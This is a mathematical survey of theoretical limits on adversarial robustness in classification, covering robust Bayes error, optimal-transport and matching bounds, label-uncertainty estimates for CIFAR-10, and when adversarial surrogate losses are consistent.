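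According to *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025), the robust Bayes classifier is unique (apart from changes at points that do not matter for the robust error) exactly when some optimal attack leaves zero probability on the points where both labels are equally likely. In the Gaussian example with r below 2σ, the labels are equally likely under the shifted distributions only at 0, which has zero probability, so the threshold there is the only solution. At r = 2σ the shifted distributions coincide, which is why the threshold and the constant classifiers tie.

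### Gaussian classes in many dimensions

If a pairing and a classifier give the same value, both are optimal. Bhagoji and colleagues use this to solve the case of two equally likely Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The adversary may add any vector from a convex, symmetric set, such as all vectors of length at most r.

As in the one-dimensional example, it is enough to consider attacks that shift the two classes toward each other, here by a fixed vector z. The means become ±(μ − z), and the Bayes error of the shifted data is Φ(−α), where

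α² = (μ − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − z).

The adversary picks the allowed z that makes α smallest, which is a convex optimisation problem. Bhagoji and colleagues show that the linear classifier with weights Σ⁻¹(μ − z) has a robust error of exactly Φ(−α). Since this equals the minimum error under the adversary's choice of z, no nonlinear classifier can do better and no other attack can do more harm. This result depends on the classes sharing a covariance. In Frank's example with unequal spreads, the best classifier predicts 1 on an interval, which a single linear threshold cannot do.

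If the set of allowed perturbations has the same shape as the noise, the best shift points along μ and the same classifier is optimal at every radius r. Otherwise the best classifier changes with r. Suppose the noise is independent across coordinates with standard deviation 1, and the adversary may change every coordinate by up to r. The best shift moves each coordinate of the mean toward zero by r, stopping at zero, so features with means within r of zero become useless.

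In one example, a strong feature has mean ±2 and 100 weak features each have mean ±0.3. Without an adversary, the weak features help a great deal, and the Bayes error is 0.016%. At r = 0.3, the adversary can shrink the weak means to 0 and the strong mean to ±1.7. The optimal classifier then ignores the weak features, and the robust Bayes error is 4.5%. The ordinary Bayes classifier still uses them, so its robust error is 17.3%.

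### Three or more classes

For two classes, a classifier gains nothing by randomising. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) shows why for finite sets of points. Let q be the probability that a randomised hypothesis classifies a given point correctly after the worst perturbation, where the adversary knows the hypothesis's probabilities but not the outcome of its random draw. For two conflicting points, the values of q add up to at most 1, because the adversary can move both points to the same location, where the probabilities of the two labels sum to 1. Any set of values that satisfies these constraints is achievable by some hypothesis. Minimising the robust error is therefore a linear program, and with two classes it always has an optimal solution in which every q is 0 or 1.

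With three classes this can fail. Place one point of each class at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side 1, all equally likely. From r = 0.5 on, every two points conflict, so a deterministic classifier can protect only one of the three, and its robust error is at least 66.7%. But until r reaches 0.577, no location is within reach of all three points. A randomised hypothesis can then choose with equal probability between the labels of the two points that can reach a given location. It labels every point correctly with probability at least 1/2, so its robust error is 50%. This is the lowest possible error, because the adversary can move each point to the midpoint of one of the two adjacent sides, chosen at random, where two labels are equally likely. From r = 0.577 on, all three points can reach the centre of the triangle, and even randomised hypotheses have an error of at least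 66.7%.

Pairwise conflicts are the same on both sides of r = 0.577, so they cannot determine the answer alone. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) adds the constraint that the values of q sum to at most 1 over every set of points from different classes that can all reach one location. For three points with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the best chance of a correct prediction is max(p₁, p₂, p₃, ½) if the conflicts are only pairwise and max(p₁, p₂, p₃) if all three can meet. The paper prints these expressions as losses, but its linear program maximises the chance of being correct, so the loss is 1 minus each expression. The triple conflict therefore lowers this chance only when every class has probability below ½.

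There can be too many of these constraints to list. Ten classes of 5,000 points each give about 10³⁷ sets to check. Dai and colleagues therefore also solve smaller programs that keep only the constraints on sets of up to m points. Dropping constraints can only lower the computed minimum error, so the result is a lower bound on the true minimum. It is also the exact minimum error for an easier game, in which the classifier receives a list of m labels that includes the right one. For the triangle with r above 0.577, keeping only pairs gives a minimum error of 50% instead of 66.7%.

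*The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2022) extends the transport formula from two classes to several by matching one input from each class at a time. The paper's other formulation describes the attack more directly. Once the adversary has moved the data, the best classifier predicts the most probable label at each location, so its accuracy is the sum over all locations of the largest class probability. The adversary lowers this sum by moving inputs from different classes to the same location. In the triangle, moving all three classes to the centre leaves an accuracy of 1/3. If only pairs can meet, each midpoint holds probability 1/6 from each of two classes, and the accuracy is 3 × 1/6 = 1/2.

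The limit can also jump when the data barely change. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, place three equally likely points of different classes at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). They measure distance by adding the horizontal and vertical differences, and set r = 1. All three points can reach the origin, so the optimal robust error is 2/3. If the third point moves left by any amount, it no longer conflicts with the others, and the error falls to 1/3. Such a jump can also happen with only two classes. In the six-point example, 4 and 5 are exactly 2r apart at r = 0.5, and moving 5 to 5.01 halves the number of lost points. Kim and Kwon prove that an arbitrarily small change in the data can abruptly lower the limit but cannot abruptly raise it.

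### Limits computed from a sample

In practice the distribution is unknown, so researchers compute the limit for a finite sample. For two classes with k points each, Bhagoji and colleagues calculate all k² distances between opposite classes, mark each as above or below 2r, and run a standard matching algorithm. They did this with 2,000 training images per class, and the result is exact for those images. If the matching has 100 pairs, no classifier can make fewer than 100 robust errors on the images.

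On average, the result underestimates the robust Bayes error of the whole distribution. Let R be that error and Rₙ the same quantity computed on n independent examples. Any fixed classifier has, on average, the same robust error on the sample as on the distribution. But Rₙ uses the best classifier for each sample, which fits chance features of that sample, so the average of Rₙ is at most R.

The gap can be as large as possible. Rₙ is zero whenever r is less than half the smallest distance between sample points of opposite classes. Suppose that inputs are uniform in a 100-dimensional cube with side 1 and that a coin toss decides each label. The true limit is 50% at every radius, including zero. Yet in a sample with 1,000 points of each class, the chance that some pair of opposite-class points lies within distance 2 is below 0.1%, because a ball of radius 2 in 100 dimensions has a volume of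 about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The computed limit is therefore almost certainly zero for every r up to 1. A low computed limit on high-dimensional data is thus weak evidence that robust classification is possible.

A high computed limit is much stronger evidence. Replacing one example changes the largest matching by at most one pair, so Rₙ is rarely far from its average. For a sample of 4,000 independent examples, a standard concentration inequality implies that Rₙ exceeds its average by more than 1.9 percentage points at most 5% of the time. The average is at most the true limit R, so subtracting 1.9 points from the computed value gives a lower bound on R with 95% confidence.

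Kim and Kwon describe these fluctuations more precisely with central limit theorems. Because of the jumps, they do not use a hard radius. In their model the adversary may move an input any distance but pays a smooth cost for it, such as (distance/r)ᵏ with k > 1, which approaches the hard radius as k grows. Let Rₙ now be the optimal value under such a cost. Their first theorem states that

√n × (Rₙ − the average of Rₙ)

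approaches a normal distribution with mean zero. Its variance is that of a function g(x, y), the optimal solution of the dual transport problem, evaluated at a random example. The theorem requires g to be unique. Kim and Kwon prove this for two classes whose distributions have densities and connected supports, provided that some probability remains unpaired. With more classes, uniqueness of g remains an assumption.

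The theorem centres Rₙ on its own average, not on the true value, so it doesn't measure the bias. A confidence interval built from it could be narrow and still miss the true value. The second theorem does centre on a true value, but only after adding random noise from a fixed smooth distribution to both the sample and the population. It therefore gives the limit for noisier data than the original, which a finite matching can no longer compute. Neither theorem covers the hard radius used in the matching calculation, where the general guarantee is still only a lower bound.

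## How close trained image classifiers come to the limit

Nobody knows p(x) for photographs, so nobody can calculate the Bayes error or the robust Bayes error of an image dataset exactly. Researchers estimate them from human annotators' votes, distances between images, or probability densities fitted to the images. The estimates differ widely. For CIFAR-10 under small perturbations, distances between training images give a lowest possible robust error of zero, while one calculation from fitted densities gives 32.5%.

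### Estimating the Bayes error from annotators' votes

If several people label the same image, the shares of their votes can serve as its soft label. Jeong, Cardone and Dytso, in *Demystifying the Optimal Performance of Multi-Class Classification*, extend the two-class soft-label estimator, which Ishida and colleagues proposed in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2023), to any number of classes. The extended version averages the share of votes that did not go to the leading class:

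estimated Bayes error = (1/n) Σᵢ (1 − largest share in the soft label of image i).

If the soft labels are exact, then with M classes and probability at least 1 − δ the estimate lies within

√[(1 − 1/M)² ln(2/δ) / 2n]

of the Bayes error. For ten classes and 10,000 images this is 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. Sampling error is therefore a minor problem, and the quality of the soft labels matters much more.

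Having too few annotators makes the estimate too low. Suppose the label of every image is a fair coin toss between two classes, so the Bayes error is 50%. Three annotators who vote at random all agree a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the average minority share is 25%. With 50 annotators, the average is 44%. With one annotator, it is always zero, so ordinary single-label datasets cannot be used this way. The bias arises because the estimator picks the leading class from the same noisy votes that it then counts, and adding more images does not remove it. Jeong and colleagues bound the bias for several kinds of noise. For example, if each entry of the soft label has an independent error distributed uniformly between −a and a, the bias is at most a(M − 1)/(M + 1).

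Their correction separates the two steps by first pooling all the labels of identical inputs to pick the leading class, then averaging the individual labels' entries for that class. As the data grow, errors with mean zero cancel. Photographs rarely repeat exactly, so for single-label data the correction pools labels over neighbouring inputs instead, which assumes that nearby images have similar class probabilities.

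Careless annotators bias the estimate of the Bayes error upwards, and pooling their labels does not remove this bias because their errors do not average to zero. If every image were unambiguous but each annotator clicked the wrong class 3% of the time, the estimate would be about 3% even though the true Bayes error was zero.

That is as large as some published estimates. In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) used the method of Ishida and colleagues to estimate Bayes errors between 3.1% and 5.2% for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and CIFAR-10. Their second paper that year, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, notes that annotators disagreed on over a third of the images in CIFAR-10H, a relabelled part of CIFAR-10. If the Bayes error is at most 5.2%, then on average fewer than one in six votes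 on the disputed images went against the majority.

### Limits from the distances between images

The matching calculation does not take annotators into account. It identifies which images of different classes an adversary could make identical. Bhagoji and colleagues applied it to classes 3 and 7 of MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They compared the limits with the performance of networks that they trained adversarially in 2019 and attacked by projected gradient descent. This attack repeatedly moves an image in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the allowed ball. Without an attack, the networks classified 99.9% of the images correctly on the first two datasets and 97% on CIFAR-10.

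When the adversary was limited by the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the networks' robust error stayed above the computed minimum, and the gap grew with the radius. With pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial training stopped converging at radii above 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Forcing every classifier to guess takes a much larger radius on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets, so by this measure CIFAR-10 is the best separated, even though it was the hardest for the networks. Some of that separation comes from the size of the images, because Euclidean distances tend to grow with the number of values, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values while an MNIST image has 784.

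Most benchmarks instead limit the largest change to any single value, known as the ℓ∞ distance. The matching calculation is not very informative under this limit. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the minimum error was almost always zero until the radius reached 0.5, where an adversary can turn every image the same uniform grey. For CIFAR-10, it was zero up to about 0.2, or 51/255. Defences at the time had worked only up to about 0.1.

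Dai and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 with more classes. On 1,000 images each of planes, birds and ships, TRADES could not bring the robust error much below 60% at a radius where the minimum was close to zero. Always guessing the same class gives 66.7%. Larger networks helped slightly at small radii and not at all at larger ones. For all ten classes, Dai and colleagues also looked up the best networks with certified robustness, meaning a mathematical proof for each counted image that no allowed perturbation changes its correct prediction:

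| Dataset, ten classes | Euclidean radius | Minimum error on the training images | Error of the best certified network (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0 | 27% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0 | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0 | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0 | 80% |

The last column overstates the networks' true robust error, because a proof can fail for an image whose classification no attack could change. The minimum applies only to images the classifier has already seen, and a finite sample tends to understate the limit for the whole distribution.

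Dai and colleagues left out conflicts among more than four images, so their ten-class results are only lower bounds. This omission matters little at the radii people use. At radius 3 on CIFAR-10, they found 3 million three-way and 10 million four-way conflicts, and none of them changed the bound. They also computed an upper bound by finding a large set of images that don't conflict, so a single classifier can get them all right. The two bounds were nearly equal at small radii. The upper bound began to rise sharply only at radius 3.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10.

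The last row of the table also implies that some classifier makes no robust errors on the CIFAR-10 training images under the usual benchmark, which lets every value change by up to 8/255. Such a perturbation has a Euclidean length of at most 8/255 × √3072 = 1.74, so an adversary with Euclidean radius 2.0 can make any of these changes, and the minimum error at that radius is zero.

Trained networks are far from the limit on new images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024) reported a robust accuracy (1 minus the robust error) of 74% at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. They extrapolated from networks of different sizes that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. In a small test, people also seemed to reach only about 90% on attacked images, because some attacks had changed the content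 so much that the original label no longer fitted. If so, part of the remaining error comes from treating the original label as correct even after an attack has changed the content.

### How much label uncertainty can explain

A matching on single-label images does not measure label uncertainty. Each image appears once, with one label, so the computed minimum error without an attack is zero, however much annotators disagree. Using human votes as soft labels can account for this disagreement. If every pair of images with different top-voted classes is more than 2r apart, the adversary cannot raise the minimum error, and the lowest robust error on the sample equals the soft-label estimate of the Bayes error, which is at most 5.2% for CIFAR-10.

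The best network in 2024 had a robust error of at least 26%. For uncertain labels to account for most of this, ambiguous or oppositely labelled images would have to lie close to typical ones, even though the available samples contain few such pairs. Zhang and Sun try to capture this possibility with estimated densities. Their calculation has three steps:

1. Blur the data by moving every input to a random point within r of it. In mathematical terms this convolves each class's density with a uniform density on the ball of radius r.
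2. Label each location with the most probable class of the blurred data, and mark every location that lies within r of two different labels.
3. Count all the blurred probability in the marked zone as error, and add the Bayes error of the blurred data outside it.

The result is meant to be the lowest robust error any classifier could achieve. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, a quarter of the usual benchmark radius, it is 32.5%, which would cap robust accuracy at 67.49%. The best certified accuracy at this radius rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, and Zhang and Sun see the cap as an explanation for the slow progress.

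Blurring alone gives a valid limit, because moving an input to a random point within r is one of the attacks the adversary may use. The Bayes error of the blurred data therefore cannot exceed the robust Bayes error. Zhang and Sun also prove that blurring never lowers the Bayes error. On Moons, a synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents, the error rose from 8.54% to 9.24% at radius 0.15. On Chan, another two-class dataset in the plane, it rose from 5.39% to 9.66%. The density of Chan varies more sharply, and blurring changed the most probable class in the middle of the plot.

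The other two steps break the guarantee because they count the perturbation twice, once in the blurring and again in the marked zone. In the Gaussian example at r = σ, the blurred data have a Bayes error of 4.1%, which is a correct but weak lower bound on the robust Bayes error of 15.9%. The full calculation gives 19.5%, which is higher than the 15.9% error of a threshold at 0. If instead all label-1 inputs are at 1.2 and all label-0 inputs are at −1.2, with r = 1, a threshold at 0 never fails, since no input can cross it. But the calculation gives an unavoidable error of 30%, because the blurred classes cover the intervals from 0.2 to 2.2 and from −2.2 to −0.2, and the marked zone, from −0.8 to 0.8, overlaps both.

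Zhang and Sun's own results for Chan contain a similar contradiction. Certified training reached a robust accuracy of 32.35% on Chan, and they report that their ceilings were 1.5 to 7.1 percentage points above the trained networks' accuracy, so the ceiling for Chan must be below 40%. But Chan has only two classes, so a classifier that always predicts the more common label has a robust accuracy of at least 50% at any radius.

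The trained networks in their experiments stayed below the ceilings (84.24% against 85.72% on Moons, and 60.12% against 67.49% on CIFAR-10). This does not prove that the ceilings hold for all classifiers, because the networks may have fallen short for other reasons. The 74% that Bartoldson and colleagues measured at 8/255 is also hard to reconcile with a ceiling of 67.49% at 2/255, since a network's robust accuracy cannot be lower at a smaller radius. The two results would be compatible only if AutoAttack had missed many successful perturbations.

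The CIFAR-10 figure also depends on the density estimate. Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on every image and adds the bumps up. In 3,072 dimensions the sample fills almost none of the space, so the overlap between the classes depends heavily on how wide the bumps are. With very narrow bumps the classes would hardly overlap, in line with the matching result. Zhang and Sun note that the computed error for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 is at least six times the Bayes error, but the computed error comes from fitted densities and the Bayes error from soft labels, so some of the difference may reflect the change of method.

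They also study a much stricter definition, under which a classifier is robust at an input only if it correctly predicts every label that can occur there and at neighbouring inputs. No prediction can match two possible labels at once, so every input with an uncertain label counts as a failure. With K classes, the unavoidable error is at least K/(K − 1) times the Bayes error, or twice for two classes. It can be far higher. If p(x) = 0.9 everywhere, every input fails, although the usual robust Bayes error is only 10%. On Moons the measured accuracy fell from 84.24% to practically zero, and on CIFAR-10 from 60.12% to 54.26%. These drops are due more to the requirement than to any weakness an adversary could exploit.

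Zhang and Evans (2022), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, use human votes differently. They count an attack as successful if the classifier gets the perturbed image's own correct label wrong, and that label may differ from the original image's. Any classifier with an ordinary error of 5% errs on a region containing 5% of the data, and an adversary who can move inputs by up to r succeeds on every input within r of that region. The best robust accuracy at this error rate therefore depends on how small the enlarged region can be.

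Earlier estimates allowed a classifier's errors to fall in any region of the right size. Zhang and Evans found that trained networks err on images whose labels are more uncertain than those of randomly chosen images, so they searched only among regions with at least a given level of label uncertainty. This restriction can only lower the estimated best accuracy, because it leaves fewer regions to search. The estimate is a limit for classifiers that err on similarly ambiguous images, and a future classifier might not do so.

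### Tolerating a small share of bad perturbations

Some researchers relax the requirement that every perturbation leave the prediction unchanged. Under probabilistic robustness, a classifier succeeds on an example if it predicts the label correctly and at most a fraction κ of random perturbations change its prediction. According to Zhang and Sun, earlier work reports an accuracy loss of about 5% at κ = 0.1, compared with 35% for certified training.

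The Gaussian example shows why the minimum error falls. If perturbations are uniform within r = σ and the threshold is at 0, the fraction of perturbations that move an input at x between 0 and r across the threshold is (r − x)/2r. This fraction exceeds κ only when x is below r(1 − 2κ), so that is the adversary's effective radius. At κ = 0.1 the radius is 0.8σ, and the error falls from 15.9% to 11.5%. As κ approaches 1/2, the error falls to the Bayes error of 2.3%.

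Zhang and Sun prove a general version of this. An optimal classifier must give each input the most common prediction in that input's neighbourhood. If it predicted anything else at x, at least half of the perturbations would change the prediction, and x would not be probabilistically robust for any κ below 1/2. The proportions of each prediction change gradually as x moves, because nearby neighbourhoods overlap. If at least 90% of the neighbourhood of x gets one prediction, that prediction must keep its majority for some distance around x. So wherever an optimal classifier is probabilistically robust, its prediction also stays the same under every perturbation up to some smaller radius.

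In one dimension the smaller radius is r(1 − 2κ), as in the Gaussian example. It shrinks quickly as the dimension grows, because two high-dimensional cubes overlap very little once one of them moves slightly along every axis. For images of CIFAR-10's size, which have 3,072 dimensions, this argument guarantees a radius of less than 0.1% of r at κ = 0.1. Probabilistic robustness may suit random disturbances, such as sensor noise, where an engineer can accept a low failure rate. But an adversary who searches for bad perturbations needs only one, even if they make up far less than 10% of the neighbourhood.

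### Networks that fail where the best classifier is robust

The evidence from natural images does not show whether a network's failure is due to the data or to the network. Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, separated the two by constructing realistic image datasets from known distributions, which let them compute the Bayes classifier. They also derived conditions under which that classifier is provably robust.

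Convolutional networks trained on these datasets were consistently vulnerable, even where the Bayes classifier was robust. Support vector machines with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel learned robust classifiers from the same data. An RBF machine scores an input by adding up contributions from training examples, and each contribution fades smoothly as the input gets farther from that example. Unless the weights are very large, the score cannot change much over distances much shorter than the kernel's width, whereas a convolutional network has no such built-in limit.

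On these datasets, neither label uncertainty nor a lack of training examples can explain the networks' vulnerability, because the Bayes classifier is robust and support vector machines learn a robust solution from the same examples. These results refute the general claim that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions, but they do not give the robust Bayes error of CIFAR-10. Richardson and Weiss chose synthetic distributions for which they could check the conditions that make the Bayes classifier robust, and natural images may not satisfy those conditions.

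They saw the same contrast between the two kinds of learner on real images, which suggests that the choice of learner matters there too. Without p(x), though, nobody can tell how much of the networks' error a better learner could remove. Only about 3% to 5% of the error comes from the labels themselves, according to the soft-label estimates, so there is room for a large improvement. The error that an adversary unavoidably adds to that depends on images within reach of two classes, which no sample contains.

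## When minimising the adversarial training loss leads to the robust Bayes error

Adversarial training minimises a surrogate loss instead of the robust error. Suppose the learner has unlimited data, can represent any measurable function, and always finds the worst perturbation. If a classifier with the lowest possible surrogate loss still doesn't have the lowest possible robust error, the choice of loss is responsible. For the logistic loss and every other convex loss, whether minimising the surrogate loss also minimises the robust error depends on the distribution of the data.

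### Surrogate losses without an adversary

A learner that uses a surrogate loss fits a real-valued score f(x) and predicts 1 where the score is positive and 0 elsewhere. An example costs φ(f(x)) if its label is 1 and φ(−f(x)) if its label is 0. The function φ is continuous, never increases, and falls to zero for large scores. Two common choices are

- the logistic loss, φ(s) = ln(1 + exp(−s)),
- the hinge loss, φ(s) = max(1 − s, 0).

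Both are convex, meaning the graph of φ never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. Convexity makes optimisation easier. For example, if the score is a linear function of x, every local minimum of the average loss is a global minimum.

A surrogate loss is consistent if every sequence of scores that drives the average surrogate loss to its minimum also drives the error to its minimum. For ordinary error, it is enough to look at one input at a time. If the label at x is 1 with probability p, a score of s has the expected loss

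L(p, s) = p·φ(s) + (1 − p)·φ(−s).

For the logistic loss, the best score is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is positive exactly when p is above 1/2. In the example with Gaussian class means at ±2σ, this score is 4x/σ, which changes sign at the Bayes threshold. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, recall that a convex loss that is differentiable at zero is consistent for ordinary error exactly when its slope there is negative. This is because L(p, s) has slope (2p − 1)·φ′(0) at s = 0. When φ′(0) is negative, raising the score above zero lowers the loss if p is above 1/2, and lowering the score below zero does so if p is below 1/2.

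At p = 1/2 the slope is zero. By convexity, ½φ(s) + ½φ(−s) is never below φ(0), so a score of zero is optimal, and small positive and negative scores are almost as good. Without an adversary, the sign of the score does not matter, because either prediction is wrong half the time.

### The ball counterexample

The signs do matter under attack, because the adversary can exploit any change of prediction within its reach. Meunier and colleagues used this to prove that no convex loss is consistent for robust error on every distribution. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* gives a simple version of their counterexample. In it, the two labels are equally likely, and the inputs of both classes are uniformly distributed on the same ball, whose radius equals the attack radius r.

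1. The input carries no information about the label, so no classifier has a robust error below 50%. A constant classifier attains 50%.
2. The lowest possible adversarial loss is φ(0). The adversary can always leave inputs alone, so the adversarial loss is at least the ordinary surrogate loss, which convexity keeps at or above φ(0). A score of zero everywhere attains this value.
3. Now let the score be 1/n everywhere except at the centre of the ball, where it is −1/n. Every point of the ball is within r of the centre, so the adversary can give any label-1 input the score −1/n, at a cost of φ(−1/n). Label-0 inputs already have the score 1/n, which also costs φ(−1/n). (An input exactly at the centre can move off it.) The adversarial loss is therefore φ(−1/n), which approaches the minimum φ(0) as n grows.
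4. Every example ends up on the wrong side of zero, so the robust error is 100% for every n.

With the logistic loss, the minimum is 0.693. At n = 100, the bad score has a loss of 0.698, while a constant score of 1/100 has a loss of 0.693 and a robust error of 50%. The constant score's loss is lower by only about 1/(2n), and this gap vanishes as the scores shrink. The two scores have the same ordinary error because they differ only at a single point, which has probability zero.

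*Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) had already described the underlying problem for linear models. When p is close to 1/2, convex losses favour scores near the decision boundary, where a classifier is easiest to attack.

Meunier and colleagues note that earlier papers on this question contradicted each other. Some counted a score of exactly zero as an error for both labels. Under that convention, convex losses fail even without an adversary, because at p = 1/2 a score of zero minimises the loss but has an error of 100% instead of 50%.

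### Losses that work for every distribution

The ball argument uses only one property of convex losses, namely that no score does better than zero when p = 1/2. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, prove that this is the only obstacle. Let M(p) be the lowest value of L(p, s) over all scores s. A loss is consistent for robust error on every distribution if and only if

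M(1/2) < φ(0).

One loss that passes is the ρ-margin loss, φ(s) = min(1, max(1 − s/ρ, 0)), which equals 1 for scores up to zero, then falls linearly to zero at s = ρ. At p = 1/2, a score of ρ has an expected loss of ½·0 + ½·1 = 1/2, while a score of zero has an expected loss of 1. Another is the shifted sigmoid, φ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(s − τ)) with τ > 0. At p = 1/2 and τ = 1, the expected loss is 0.73 for a score of zero and close to 0.5 for very large scores. Without the shift (τ = 0), every score has an expected loss of exactly 0.5 at p = 1/2, so the ordinary sigmoid fails even though it isn't convex. Meunier and colleagues had conjectured that a family of losses including the shifted sigmoid would work, and Frank and Niles-Weed confirmed it.

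The proof that the criterion is sufficient uses the game between classifier and adversary. When the adversarial loss is close to its minimum, the scores must nearly minimise the ordinary surrogate loss on the data after an optimal attack. If the loss meets the criterion, there is a fixed c > 0 such that scores between −c and c are clearly suboptimal for every value of p, so attacked inputs rarely have such scores. The attack must also be nearly the worst one for these scores. If it moves a label-1 input to a point with a score above c when another point within r of the input has a score of zero or less, moving to that other point would have raised the loss by at least φ(0) − φ(c), so this can happen only rarely. The adversary can therefore cause almost no errors beyond those the optimal attack already causes.

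For the ρ-margin loss a direct argument is enough. An example that fails under attack costs exactly 1, and no example costs less than zero, so the adversarial loss is never below the robust error. Conversely, any classifier can use the scores ρ and −ρ, which make the two equal. The minimum adversarial loss is therefore the robust Bayes error, and for every score function

robust error − robust Bayes error ≤ adversarial ρ-margin loss − its minimum.

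In the ball example, the bad scores have a ρ-margin loss of 1 for every n, while the minimum is 1/2, so their failure now shows up in the loss.

The ρ-margin loss and the shifted sigmoid are harder to minimise than a convex loss. The ρ-margin loss is flat for scores below zero, so a misclassified example contributes no gradient. The shifted sigmoid is never completely flat, but at τ = 1 and a score of −10 its slope is only about 0.00002, while the logistic loss has a slope of almost 1 there. Training may therefore get stuck far from the minimum, even though reaching it would lead to the robust Bayes error. For linear scores, a non-convex loss also removes the guarantee that every local minimum is global. Neural networks lack that guarantee even with a convex loss, so for them the main drawback is the weak gradients.

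### When convex losses also work

A convex loss that fails on the ball can still work on other distributions. Frank (2024) shows in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that, for a distribution with a density, a convex loss that is consistent for ordinary error is also consistent for robust error exactly when the robust Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy.

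Suppose two robust Bayes classifiers predict 1 on the regions A₁ and A₂, respectively. They are equivalent up to degeneracy if every measurable region that contains A₁ ∩ A₂ and lies inside A₁ ∪ A₂ also gives a robust Bayes classifier. This means that relabelling the points on which the two disagree, in any pattern, does not raise the robust error. The robust Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all robust Bayes classifiers are equivalent in this sense.

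The definition allows differences that the adversary makes irrelevant. In one of Frank's examples, inputs lie between −1 and 1. Those within 0.25 of zero have label 0 and make up 10% of the data, and the rest have label 1. At r = 0.2, predicting 1 everywhere gives the lowest possible robust error, 10%. Predicting 0 on any part of the interval from −0.05 to 0.05, and 1 elsewhere, gives the same robust error, because the adversary can push every label-0 input out of the interval but cannot push any label-1 input into it. These classifiers can still differ in ordinary error.

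For Frank's Gaussian classes with the same mean and different spreads, the best classifier assigns an interval around the mean to one class. At every adversarial radius, this solution is unique apart from details such as whether the interval includes its endpoints. The logistic loss is therefore consistent for this distribution however strong the adversary is.

In the uniform example, where the label is 1 exactly when x is positive, the robust Bayes classifier is not unique. At r = 0.1, every threshold between −0.1 and 0.1 has the minimum robust error of 10%, because moving the threshold within this range protects as many inputs of one class as it exposes of the other. Another classifier predicts 0 below −0.1, predicts 1 above 0.1, and alternates between the labels in very fine stripes in between. The region where it predicts 1 lies between those of the two extreme thresholds, but its robust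 error is 20%, because an adversary can make it misclassify every input from −0.2 to 0.2.

The stripes remain possible under the logistic loss. Let the scores be 1/n and −1/n on the stripes, n above 0.1 and −n below −0.1. As n grows, the adversarial loss approaches 0.2·ln 2, or about 0.139. No score function can achieve a lower loss, because the adversary can still merge inputs of opposite classes in pairs, and each merged pair has a total loss of at least 2·φ(0). The loss therefore approaches its minimum while the robust error stays at twice the robust Bayes error.

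Such ties can also occur when labels are noisy. Frank gives a version in which p(x) is 1/4 below zero and 3/4 above it. The Bayes classifier is unique, but the robust Bayes classifier is again not unique at any positive radius. At r = 0.1 the best robust error is 32.5%, and stripes raise it to 40%. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* uses the same label probabilities but leaves an empty gap between the two halves. If the gap is at least 2r wide, the adversary cannot raise the minimum loss, and the robust Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy.

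For Gaussian classes with means at ±2σ and equal spreads, convex losses are consistent when the perturbation radius r is below 2σ, where the threshold at 0 is the only optimal classifier. When r is at least 2σ, both constant classifiers are optimal, so a given class can be assigned either the empty set or the whole line. Every region lies between these two, and most regions are far from optimal, so convex losses are no longer consistent.

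In all these cases, the loss leaves a prediction undetermined where an optimal attack makes both labels equally likely. If such points have positive probability after every optimal attack, Frank can choose a bad pattern of signs there and shrink the scores toward zero, as in the ball. If they have probability zero after some optimal attack, the learner has almost no data on which it can err. This second half of the theorem does not require the distribution to have a density. It covers every distribution whose robust Bayes error is zero, such as one whose classes are more than 2r apart.

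### From a gap in loss to a gap in robust error

Consistency describes only what happens as the loss approaches its minimum, but a real training run stops somewhat above it. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, June 2025) uses this gap to bound the robust error. In the bounds below, the excess loss is the adversarial surrogate loss minus its lowest value over all functions.

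If the robust Bayes error is zero, then

robust error ≤ excess loss / φ(0).

An example that fails under attack has a worst score on the wrong side of zero, so its loss is at least φ(0). The minimum loss is zero in this case, so the robust error is at most the excess loss divided by φ(0). For the logistic loss, 1/φ(0) is about 1.44, so an excess loss of 0.01 guarantees a robust error of at most about 1.4%.

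When the robust Bayes error is positive, the bound depends on how uncertain the labels are after an optimal attack. Let p* be the probability of label 1 at a point after the attack, and suppose that p* is at least a away from 1/2 almost everywhere. Then

robust error − robust Bayes error ≤ 2.62 × excess loss / (φ(0) − M(1/2 − a)),

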